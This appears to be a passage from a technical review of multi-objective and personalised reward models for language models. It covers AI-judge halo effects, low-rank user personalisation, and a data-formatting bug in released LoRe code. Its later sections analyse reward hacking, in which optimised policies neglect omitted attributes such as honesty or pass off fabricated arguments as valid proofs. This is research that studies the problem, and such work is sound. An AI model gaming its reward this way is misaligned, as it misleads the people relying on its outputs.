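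A second experiment supports the anchoring explanation, though the effect was small. It varied whether GPT-3.5 rated coherence first, second, third or fourth. The model's rank correlation with the experts was 0.400 when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came last. UltraFeedback avoids this kind of anchoring by using a separate prompt for each aspect, but GPT-4 rates four responses together, so the responses can still influence one another's ratings.

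*Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) found that the effect depends on the attribute. Ratings of accuracy and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.92 for AI agents and 0.71 for people. The correlation between truthfulness and the speaker's trustworthiness was almost the same, at 0.68 for agents and 0.67 for people. The correlation between truthfulness and comprehensibility was lower for agents, at 0.20 compared with 0.32. If the agents had a general tendency to give similar ratings, all three correlations would have been higher for them than for people.

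Combining several judges doesn't necessarily remove a halo effect. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates each judge's reliability on each dimension and learns how the dimensions correlate. Using these correlations raised agreement with human ratings by only 0.004 to 0.011 on two benchmarks. The method assumes that a judge's errors on different dimensions are independent, so if a judge's general impression of a response raises all its ratings, the method can count this as a real correlation between the dimensions.

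### Rubrics written for each prompt

Rubric-based rewards replace the fixed list of attributes with criteria for a particular prompt. For a question about a medicine, the rubric might ask whether the response gives the maximum dose, warns about alcohol and advises seeing a doctor if symptoms persist. An AI judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and a common way to compute the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

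reward = Σwc / Σw

Specific criteria leave less room for a general impression than a rating of "helpfulness" does. But a rubric with ten criteria may not measure ten independent dimensions, since a thorough response may meet most of them and a careless one may meet few. If the judge marks all ten in one output, its early marks may affect the later ones. Because each prompt has its own rubric, researchers can't compute one correlation matrix for the whole system. They would need many responses to the same prompt to measure how its criteria correlate.

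### Training on choices and ratings together

Choices between responses are easier to collect than good ratings of several attributes. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model on both at once, with one head for choices and several for ratings, all using the same embedding. The total loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the choices plus the squared error on the ratings. They argue that the ratings help the embedding capture finer differences in quality, while the choices improve the rating heads when rating data is scarce.

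The robustness test used prompts from a different source than the training data. The reward models had a 2-billion-parameter backbone and were trained on choices from a Skywork dataset and ratings from HelpSteer2. The ratings were limited to responses that also appeared in the Skywork data, so the joint model was trained on no extra text. A policy was then optimized for reward, either through reinforcement learning or by generating up to 405 responses and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger reward model, trained on data from the same source as the new prompts, scored the results.

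The joint model did better than all the alternatives under both methods. Its single score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the predicted ratings. Training the two kinds of model separately and combining their scores helped with reinforcement learning, but this combination was worse than an ordinary single-score model at picking the best of many responses. The joint model's advantage therefore seems to come more from the shared embedding than from combining scores. Since the results were evaluated by another reward model, the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer them.

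Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that the average predicted rating is at least

c × (single score) − ε

for constants c and ε. The proof assumes that the ratings and the choices agree overall. It also assumes that embeddings have a limited length, which limits both scores, so the inequality always holds for a large enough ε. It is informative only when ε is small. Even then, it concerns the average rating, so a response with a high single score could still have a low rating for correctness.

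### When a weighted sum can express a trade-off

Like a reward head, a weighted sum of objectives sets a fixed exchange rate between them. This works if people would accept the same rate for every response. A weighted sum can also give one objective strict priority when the ratings are whole numbers on a limited scale. If safety and helpfulness are both rated from 0 to 4, weighting safety more than four times as heavily as helpfulness means that one point of safety outweighs any difference in helpfulness.

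A weighted sum can't represent a preference in which the value of one quality depends on another. For example, detail improves correct medical advice but can make wrong advice more dangerous. In a weighted sum, an extra point of detail changes the score by the same amount in both cases. ArmoRM has the same limitation because its gate depends only on the prompt, so correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt get the same weights. If the reward included the product of correctness and detail, extra detail could affect the two scores differently.

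A weighted sum of objectives also can't select some compromises. Suppose three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and caution. All three are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other response does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced response, even though someone who wanted at least 3 on each objective would choose it. If the balanced response scored (6, 6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

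Improving one objective may not require sacrificing another. Tsoi and Dönmez trained policies with several weightings of helpfulness and a second objective. With HelpSteer's correctness ratings, both objectives improved at every weighting. With UltraFeedback, the second objective got worse at every weighting, even though the starting model's scores on the two objectives were correlated at 0.81 to 0.88. The trained policies wrote long, repetitive answers of up to about 970 words. When the researchers restricted repetition during generation, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the policies generated text.

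Policies can also take a target score for each objective instead of weights. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) put the desired scores in the prompt and fine-tuned a language model to write responses that match them. In principle, a user could then ask for 4 on helpfulness and 4 on caution. The method still starts from a user's weights, however, and converts them into targets. Requesting the maximum on every objective with at least an average weight, and lowering the targets only for the rest, worked better than setting targets in direct proportion to the weights. The comparison used average scores over 2,000 prompts, which can look balanced even if each response does well on only one objective.

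## How many dimensions separate one person's preferences from another's

A reward model can adjust its weights to the prompt, as ArmoRM does, and still score a response the same way for every reader. If one reader wants a list and another wants prose, a shared score will disappoint one of them. Each reader could have a separate reward head, but a head for a 4,096-entry embedding has 4,096 weights, and few people supply enough comparisons to fit them. Low-rank personalisation avoids this by having all users share a few basis rewards. The score of response y to prompt x for user u is

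r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the embedding, V is a matrix with K columns, and w_u is user u's list of K weights. Each column of V is a reward head, so multiplying the embedding by V gives K scores, which w_u combines into one score. User u's reward head is the product Vw_u.

Separate reward heads for 643 users would have about 2.6 million weights. With K = 8, the shared matrix and all the user weights total 37,912 numbers, and each new user adds only eight. However, this requires every user's reward head to lie in the same space of at most K dimensions.

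### Signed and non-negative weights

Suppose Ana likes jokes, Ben dislikes them just as much, and v is the direction for jokes. If weights can be negative, one column, v, is enough to represent both preferences, with a weight of +1 for Ana and −1 for Ben.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With one column, Ana and Ben both get a weight of 1 and therefore the same reward. Distinguishing them takes a second column, −v, so that Ana's weights are (1, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1). Someone indifferent to jokes would have (0.5, 0.5). There is still only one dimension of difference, but K is 2 with this requirement and 1 without it. K weights that must add up to 1 allow only K − 1 dimensions of difference, because the last weight is determined by the others.

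For Eldagla and colleagues' simulated users, one column with signed weights predicted 89.0 per cent of choices, and two columns with non-negative weights predicted 88.8 per cent. One column with non-negative weights predicted only 50.9 per cent, which is close to guessing. Accuracy levelled off by K = 4, although the users' preferences were built from ten concepts.

### How many basis rewards the methods use

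Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) introduced PReF, which combines basis rewards using signed weights, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They first tested it on 84 users simulated by GPT-4o, each with two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as verbose and concise. PReF used eight basis rewards for these users, one more than the number of pairs.

PReF used six dimensions, called basis rewards, for the PRISM dataset. The method needs several people to judge the same responses, which PRISM doesn't provide, so GPT-4o chose between responses on behalf of the 1,500 participants, based on their survey answers. The six dimensions therefore describe how GPT-4o expects these people to differ. With 40 choices per user, using more than six basis rewards brought little improvement, but more choices might have supported a higher number, since additional basis rewards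 need more data to fit.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a probability distribution instead of a point. An encoder turns each of the user's past comparisons into a normal distribution, then combines these distributions, giving more influence to the more certain ones. Each basis reward also has a normal distribution, and the closer that distribution is to the user's, the more weight the basis reward gets. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

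| Method | Basis rewards (K) | Users | Effect of raising K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 8 for the seven trait pairs, 6 for PRISM | simulated, plus 28 volunteers in a final test | little gain beyond 6 on PRISM |
| LoRe | chosen from 2 to 50 on held-out data | 2,000 simulated, 40 annotators of summaries, 1,286 PRISM participants | accuracy fell when Eldagla and colleagues reran it |
| Variational method | 8, or 12 for PRISM | 2,000 simulated, 40 annotators of summaries, 1,246 PRISM participants | slight decline beyond 8 or 12 |
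| Reward Basis Decomposition | 1 to 20 | 200 annotators from Community Alignment | no gain |

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also describes individuals through reward features that people share. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues adjust the reward model's weights for each user and restrict all users' adjustments to a common low-rank form. On summaries, this raised accuracy to 74.65 per cent, compared with 73.25 per cent for the best earlier method. The rank limits how the weights can change, and a single change can affect many preferences, so it isn't a count of the ways in which people differ.

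### Gains for simulated and real users

The simulated users in the LoRe experiments mix the scores of ten existing reward models in random non-negative proportions. LoRe fits the same kind of formula, so the test favours it. The next table compares a single reward model for everyone with a personalised one. It uses the most varied simulated population and, for summaries, 150 training comparisons per annotator. The last two columns come from the experiments of Lee, Kweon and colleagues, who used a smaller backbone.

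| Accuracy in per cent, single model → personalised | LoRe, as published | LoRe, rerun | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 86.4 → 93.8 | 90.4 → 89.0 | 90.4 → 95.3 |
| Annotators of summaries | 63.7 → 66.5 | 60.9 → 61.7 | 60.9 → 62.9 |
| PRISM participants | 62.5 → 71.0 | 60.1 → 60.0 | 60.1 → 61.8 |

The variational method gained 4.9 points on simulated users but only about two on real ones. Some of that gain may not come from information about the user. On PRISM, its lead over the next best method was largest when it had just one comparison from a new user, which can reveal very little about a person. The method also depends heavily on its training loss, which gives uncertain predictions less influence. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 per cent, below that of the single model.

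PReF's test with volunteers has a similar gap. PReF learned a set of basis rewards from simulated users, then used 15 choices from each of 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, to set that person's weights for those rewards. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred a personalised revision of GPT-4o's answer to the original 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent). But Shenfeld and colleagues did not show volunteers revisions chosen with someone else's weights. If most volunteers liked the same revisions, they could have preferred the personalised ones even if the weights captured no differences between them.

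### Separating shared and personal preferences

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, makes it possible to measure what the personal part adds. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The vector w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. With z again the chosen embedding minus the rejected one, training minimises the average of

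−log σ(zᵀV(w̄ + δ_u))

plus one penalty on the length of Vw̄ and another on the lengths of the personal terms Vδ_u. The two penalties have separate strengths, so training can hold back personal deviations without weakening the shared preference. After training, setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population. The resulting drop in accuracy on new comparisons measures the value of the personal terms.

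The individual columns of V have no fixed meaning in this model. If one column rewards humour and another formality, a researcher could replace them with their sum and their difference, adjust everyone's weights to match, and leave every score unchanged. A researcher therefore can't name the columns and count them as values. The study reports only the shared direction Vw̄ and each user's direction V(w̄ + δ_u), because such replacements don't change them.

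The main experiment used embeddings from Skywork and 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Skywork's reward head correctly predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out choices. The new model did 3.0 points better at every K from 1 to 20, but setting all the personal terms to zero changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the whole improvement came from the shared direction.

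Removing the penalty on the personal terms made no difference, so the penalty doesn't explain this result. The personal terms also didn't help when the researchers looked only at the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons each. In another test, they fitted the shared parts on 140 annotators and learned personal terms for 60 new ones. Compared with using the shared direction alone, adding the personal terms lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five comparisons per new annotator and by 0.5 points with 50.

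The result was the same on PRISM, which has much less data per person. A direction fitted to one participant predicted that participant's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

### Planted preferences

Finding no personal preferences could mean that the method can't detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues planted some to test it. Their main control had 60 simulated users who judged the same 1,200 responses. On one split of the data, a single direction shared by all users predicted 52 per cent of choices, while a direction fitted to each user predicted 91 per cent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting their choices than another user's direction.

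They also planted preferences in PRISM's real embeddings. They picked a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and divided participants into two groups with opposite preferences along it. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. Accuracy was 88 per cent with personal directions and 57 per cent with a single direction for everyone.

This shows that 15 comparisons can be enough to find a strong personal preference. The planted preference was very strong, though, at half the median length of the difference between a chosen and a rejected embedding. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically accounts for about 1/64 of a vector's length, so the planted preference was about 32 times larger than the usual variation along such a direction. The only other strength tested was eight times larger still. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their method could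 have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the embedding represents differently.

### A formatting fault in LoRe's code

The null result seems to contradict LoRe's published gain on PRISM, from 62.5 to 71.0 per cent. Eldagla and colleagues ran the released LoRe code and found that it stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as Python lists, so the rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas.

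A reward model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The held-out comparisons had the same punctuation, so testing on them gave an accuracy of about 0.98 and didn't reveal the problem. When both responses had the same format, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the original reward model's.

The fault also reduced the number of dimensions, because all the basis rewards converged on the one direction that detected the punctuation. The users therefore appeared to share a single preference. With the corrected data, they no longer collapsed onto one direction. A second error in the code took a column from an internal layer of the network instead of from the trained reward head.

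It isn't clear how much the formatting fault contributed to the published result, since 71.0 per cent is far below 98 per cent. Eldagla and colleagues say the LoRe team told them privately that the fault had affected the published accuracies. Lee, Kweon and colleagues also found no gain from LoRe on PRISM when they reran it with a different backbone. LoRe's published 71.0 per cent is therefore poor evidence that a few basis rewards capture how PRISM's participants differ.

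### A preference for prose or lists

Movva and colleagues did find personal differences in Community Alignment. They took the regression that they had used to find expressed preferences and let each feature's effect vary from annotator to annotator:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + c_u z + gℓ)

As before, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length, but each annotator u now has their own coefficient c_u. The coefficients for a feature follow a normal distribution across annotators, and the standard deviation τ measures how much people differ on that feature.

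Annotators differed most over format. For prose instead of a list, the average coefficient was −0.37 and τ was 0.42. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred prose. No other feature had a τ above 0.22, and the lowest values were around 0.07. Some differences were related to demographics. For example, the effect of traditional, cautious advice varied by country, and the effect of environmental sustainability varied by country and political orientation.

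These estimates put a rough upper limit on the number of dimensions. If the coefficients for the 31 features varied independently, the published values of τ would imply a participation ratio between about 7 and 21, depending on the 21 features whose τ lies between the published extremes. Correlations between the coefficients would lower the ratio, for instance if people who like prose in travel advice also like it in draft letters. Many of these dimensions would also be too weak to help much in predicting choices.

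Movva and colleagues fitted a shared model to the less active annotators. To test whether personalising it improved prediction, they gave each more active annotator a personal coefficient for prose and kept the shared values for everything else. Learning this coefficient from 16 of an annotator's conversations raised the AUC on that person's other conversations by up to 1.1 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain.

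### What could reconcile the two results

| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between people | K weights on directions learned from the data | one weight, on prose or lists |
| Data per person | median of 225 comparisons, or 5 to 50 for new annotators | 1 to 16 conversations |
| People used for the shared model | the same annotators, or a sample of others | less active annotators |
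| Effect of the personal weights | less than 0.1 points of accuracy, or a loss for new annotators | up to 1.1 per cent in AUC |

Movva and colleagues already knew which feature divided people most, so they had to estimate only one number per person. They also knew how widely that number varied, which kept estimates from a few conversations within a plausible range. Reward Basis Decomposition had to find the directions of disagreement among 4,096 dimensions. It also had to estimate eight weights per person, so a useful estimate for formatting may come with seven noisy ones. Using K = 1 doesn't solve this, because a single weight can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the entire shared preference, and so can't represent someone who likes prose but otherwise agrees with the majority.

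The measures also differ. A personal weight that moves a prediction from 55 to 70 per cent can improve the AUC but not accuracy, because the predicted winner stays the same. Only about four of the 32 features are active in an average pair, so a person's taste for prose may affect few comparisons.

Part of the AUC gain may also come from a difference between groups of annotators rather than between individuals. The shared model came from less active annotators. If the more active ones, as a group, felt differently about lists, personal coefficients would correct for that difference and improve predictions even if everyone in the group had identical tastes. This might explain a gain of 1.1 per cent, but it can't explain most of the estimated variation in τ unless the two groups differ greatly.

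A direct test would use the same annotators for both methods and let only the formatting weight vary in Reward Basis Decomposition. It would measure accuracy and AUC using each person's own weight, the group's average weight, and another person's weight. If a person's own weight performed better than both alternatives, the gain would have to come from individual taste.

The choice of comparisons could matter as much as their number. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 answers to questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about a user were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions. Movva and colleagues got larger gains from a few conversations when they picked those where the format differed most. A typical annotator's 225 comparisons may include few that show how that person differs from others.

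### Few differences, many shared values

Low rank across users says little about how many things each user values. Suppose a reward depends on 20 attributes, and everyone gives the same weights to 19 of them, including accuracy and safety. People differ only in how much they like prose. Each user's reward head is then

w_u = s + a_u p

where s contains the 19 shared preferences, p is the direction for prose, and a_u is the user's taste for it. Two basis rewards, s and p, describe everybody exactly. After subtracting the average head, only p remains, so the number of dimensions separating people is one, although the reward depends on 20 attributes.

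The shared direction in Community Alignment seems to capture something people have in common. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The two directions predicted 67.0 and 67.2 per cent of the second half's choices, and their scores correlated at 0.92. The cosine between the directions was only 0.37, so cosine is again a poor guide to whether two directions give similar scores.

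This agreement doesn't extend to every dataset. The shared direction from PRISM predicted 59.8 per cent of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 per cent for Skywork's original head and 70.5 per cent for the direction fitted to Community Alignment. The people, prompts and responses all differ between the two datasets, so the gap could come from any of them.

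## What optimisation does when the reward leaves out a dimension

A reward model can predict most people's choices and still leave out an attribute they all value if it nearly always rises and falls with one that the model scores. The omission barely reduces accuracy on the training data, but it can do much more harm once a policy trains on the score.

### A reward that covers one of two attributes

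Suppose the true value of a response is a + b, where a is helpfulness and b is honesty, and the reward is a alone. In the training data the two attributes have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between the reward and the true value is then

(1 + 0.9) / √(2 + 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.975

If the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the better response gets the higher reward in about 93 per cent of pairs. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think this reward model was excellent.

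Now suppose the policy has limited room to improve, so that a² + b² can't exceed 1. The true value, a + b, is highest at a = b = 0.71, where it is 1.41. The reward counts only a, so it is highest at a = 1 and b = 0, where the true value is 1. Training that starts at the best point and maximises the reward therefore loses 29 per cent of the true value.

Most of the loss in true value comes as a approaches 1. Raising a from 0.71 to 0.9 lowers the true value only from 1.41 to 1.34, but raising it from 0.99 to 1 lowers the true value from 1.13 to 1. The effect also depends on the starting point. A weak policy that begins at (0.3, 0.3) has a true value of 0.6, so optimising even the flawed reward raises its true value.

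*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric condition for the turning point. Once a policy reaches the feasible boundary, increasing the reward further lowers the true value if the angle between the reward and the true value is larger than the angle between the reward and the line perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, the first angle is 45 degrees. The second is also 45 degrees at the best point, (0.71, 0.71), and shrinks as the policy moves toward (1, 0), so the true value starts to decline at the best point.

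### When the correlation breaks down

Selecting responses for high reward can still improve honesty (b), even though the reward leaves it out, because selection alone doesn't break the link between a and b. If a policy draws 100 responses from the training distribution and keeps the one with the highest reward, that response will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on a and 2.3 on b.

The harm occurs when the policy learns to write responses that were very rare in the data. In the example, a exceeds b by two standard deviations in only about four responses per million. Such responses barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy, so that accuracy is little evidence of how well it scores them.

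*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. One example is a traffic simulator that rewards average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely.

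They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, ρ is the correlation, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. With ρ = 0.975, the true value must rise whenever the proxy gain exceeds 0.22√χ².

The bound guarantees a true gain only when optimisation is limited. Suppose training reweights normally distributed responses in favour of a and raises the average of a by d standard deviations, which makes χ² equal to exp(d²) − 1. The bound then guarantees a true gain of 0.73 for d = 1 and 0.37 for d = 2, but no gain beyond about d = 2.1. The true value would keep rising in this case because b rises with a, but the bound must hold for every policy at the same distance from the base, including those that lower b.

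Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of Kullback-Leibler divergence, because χ² grows much faster when a policy produces text that was very unlikely before optimisation. The penalty limits the damage from an omitted attribute even if nobody knows which attribute is missing.

### Unmeasured tasks

Economists had studied the problem earlier, in contracts between employers and workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

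In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for a unit of measured effort is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from additional effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of additional unmeasured effort rises as the worker does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each additional unit of measured effort.

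Suppose a measured and an unmeasured task are each worth 1 per unit, and each unit of effort on the measured task displaces half a unit on the unmeasured one. The best bonus for the measured task is then 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 3, the best bonus is −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful.

The argument depends on the tasks competing for effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes when more effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The conclusion reverses if the tasks are complements. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, C₁₂ would be negative, and the employer should pay more for test scores than the scores alone are worth.

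Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when it is best to pay no bonus. A home contractor can work on finishing on time, which is measurable, or on getting the details right, which isn't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the two compete for the contractor's time, a fixed wage is best. The result also assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. In a language model, the closest equivalent to that willingness is the honesty it has from pretraining, which the reward leaves out and strong optimisation may displace.

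### Omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach the harsher conclusion that optimising an incomplete reward can make things worse without limit. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. A resource constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The reward increases with each attribute it covers, but it covers fewer than L.

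Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, lowering that attribute a little would free resources to raise a rewarded one, so the reward could still increase.

Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity or minus infinity within the set. A low enough floor on an omitted attribute then lets optimisation push utility below any level.

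Suppose utility is a + b, but the reward counts only a. The constraint is exp(a) + exp(b) ≤ 2, and the policy starts at (0, 0). Lowering b allows a to rise, but a always stays below ln 2, or about 0.693. Lowering b to −5 raises a to 0.690 and reduces utility to −4.3. Lowering b further to −10 adds only another 0.003 to a and reduces utility to −9.3, but a thorough optimiser still does it because the reward increases.

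The shape of the constraint determines whether this happens. If the constraint were a + b ≤ 1, each unit taken from b would add a full unit to a, and utility would stay at 1 however far b fell. The compactness condition rules out this case for that reason.

How low an omitted attribute can go matters as much as the shape of the constraint. In the earlier example, with a² + b² ≤ 1, the loss stops at b = 0 because pushing b below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The same is true of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, a recommender system with four attributes whose squares add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. A reward that covers only advertising revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.1 of each and no diversity or community well-being, for a total of 14.1, which is a serious but limited loss.

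Even with a low floor, the conclusion holds only if the optimiser runs to completion. In the paper's simulation, utility rose at first and fell only later. One of the two proposed ways to avoid the fall is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. In the two-attribute example, a policy that starts at (0.3, 0.3) and can't change b ends at (0.95, 0.3), with a true value of 1.25 instead of 1. This is difficult to apply because nobody has a complete list of the attributes to hold fixed.

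The other option is to keep updating the reward to cover the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. If the policy starts at (0.3, 0.95), the reward should favour attribute a until the policy reaches (0.71, 0.71), and optimisation should then stop. This works if people update the reward often enough to keep up with changes in the policy, and if the policy lowers omitted attributes only when doing so helps a rewarded one.

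Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, in settings where maximising an arbitrary reward is far worse than acting at random. Under their conditions, a reward that is safe for a very capable agent to optimise needs an impractically large number of bits of information about what people want. A reward with many dimensions could still contain too little of this information. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives useful results.

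### Evaluation that covers too few dimensions

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI systems. A policy divides a fixed budget of effort among N attributes, with diminishing returns to each, and the evaluation covers K of them. The policy behaves as if it gave each attribute this weight:

covered: λr + (1 − λ)w
not covered: (1 − λ)w

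Here w is the attribute's true importance, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of behaviour that the reward drives. Values the policy has already internalised drive the rest.

If quality is the square root of effort, then a² + b² is the total effort, so this model has the same limit as the earlier example. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, helpfulness has a weight of 1 and honesty 0.5. The policy moves to (0.89, 0.45), where the true value is 1.34.

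Wang and Huang prove that uncovered attributes never get more effort than they would in the best allocation, and that the true value is always below the best possible. Both results follow from the fixed budget and the lower relative weight on uncovered attributes. The theorem compares the outcome with the best allocation, not with the policy before training, so it doesn't show that optimisation makes anything worse. In the example, doubling the effort budget would raise the true value to 1.90, above the previous maximum of 1.41.

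The conclusion doesn't hold if the evaluation covers every attribute in the right proportions. It is weaker if the same effort improves several attributes, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. Wang and Huang argue that some underinvestment remains as long as an uncovered attribute doesn't perfectly follow the covered ones.

They also claim that a reward model with a single score has K = 1, however complex it is inside. This doesn't follow from their proof, in which K is the number of attributes with a weight in the reward. The score a + b is one number, but it covers both attributes and leads to the best allocation. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a task needs. Problems arise when the score omits or misjudges something and an optimiser can exploit the error.

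A second theorem concerns AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds an attribute (whether the agent used it properly), and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools produce 55 attributes and 100 tools produce 5,050. An evaluation that measures five attributes per tool would then cover 91 per cent of the attributes for ten tools and 10 per cent for 100 tools.

Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound, but their model doesn't always imply this. Suppose all attributes matter equally, quality is again the square root of effort, and λ = 0.5 with r = 1. A covered attribute then gets four times as much effort as an uncovered one. If the evaluation covers 10 per cent of attributes, they receive 31 per cent of the effort and the policy loses 3.5 per cent of the best possible value. If it covers 1 per cent, they receive 4 per cent of the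 effort and the loss is 0.5 per cent. Low coverage does much more damage when λ is close to 1, so that the reward drives nearly all behaviour. A policy whose evaluation covers 1 per cent of attributes then achieves only about a tenth of the best possible value.

### Omitted, merged and misweighted attributes

The theorems mostly concern attributes that have no weight in the reward. A reward model can also merge two attributes or give the wrong weights to attributes it represents separately. The table compares these faults under the limit a² + b² ≤ 1.

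| Fault | Reward | True value | Policy's choice | Value reached | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b omitted | a | a + b | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| a and b merged | a + b | a + b | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| a and b merged, different prompt | a + b | a + 3b | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| b has half the right weight | a + 0.5b | a + b | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.34 | 1.41 |

Merging attributes into one direction does no harm as long as it mixes them in the right proportions, but those proportions can change with the question. For a medical question, honesty might matter three times as much as helpfulness, but a model with one direction for both can't change their relative weights. Retraining the reward head won't help until the backbone separates the two.

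Merging two attributes can do more damage when one is only a sign of the other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a flawed reward that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If validity and the appearance of validity share a direction, the policy can raise its score by producing whichever is easier.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that treats a step toward a goal as a goal in itself. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a long time in a state that gives little. If the reward function also gives M/20 for every moment spent at the intermediate step, and each attempt at the goal takes more than 20 moments, the agent gets more reward on average by staying at that step, so a small error in the reward function keeps it from the goal altogether.

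A wrong trade-off is easier to repair, since changing the weights in the reward head is enough. The loss also grows gradually as the weight on b falls. In the example, halving that weight reduces the true value by 5 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth reduces the true value by 23 per cent. Omitting b is the extreme case, where its weight is zero. If b still has its own direction in the embedding, a new reward head can restore b to the reward.

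The effort a policy puts into an attribute depends on that attribute's weight relative to the others, so an attribute can get too much effort even when the reward underweights it. Suppose the true value is a + b, the reward is 0.9a, and λ = 0.5. The policy then puts 78 per cent of its effort into a, where 50 per cent would be best, because b has no weight in the reward. This is a counterexample to Wang and Huang's claim that a covered attribute gets too little effort whenever its weight in the reward is below its true importance.

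A reward can also trade off what matters against a feature that should have zero weight. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability and s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable responses, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

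*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses a different classification, which separates misweighting from ontological and scope errors. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. In a scope error, it measures the right thing in only part of the domain, such as traffic speed on highways but not on local streets. A reward model with a scope error could respond to honesty in factual questions but not in personal advice, so honesty would show up in some tests and not in others.

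### The case for fewer dimensions

Extra dimensions seem protective in these results, but each one also gives the learner more to estimate. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay, argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels. It treats the inconsistency of human values as a side effect of that compression.

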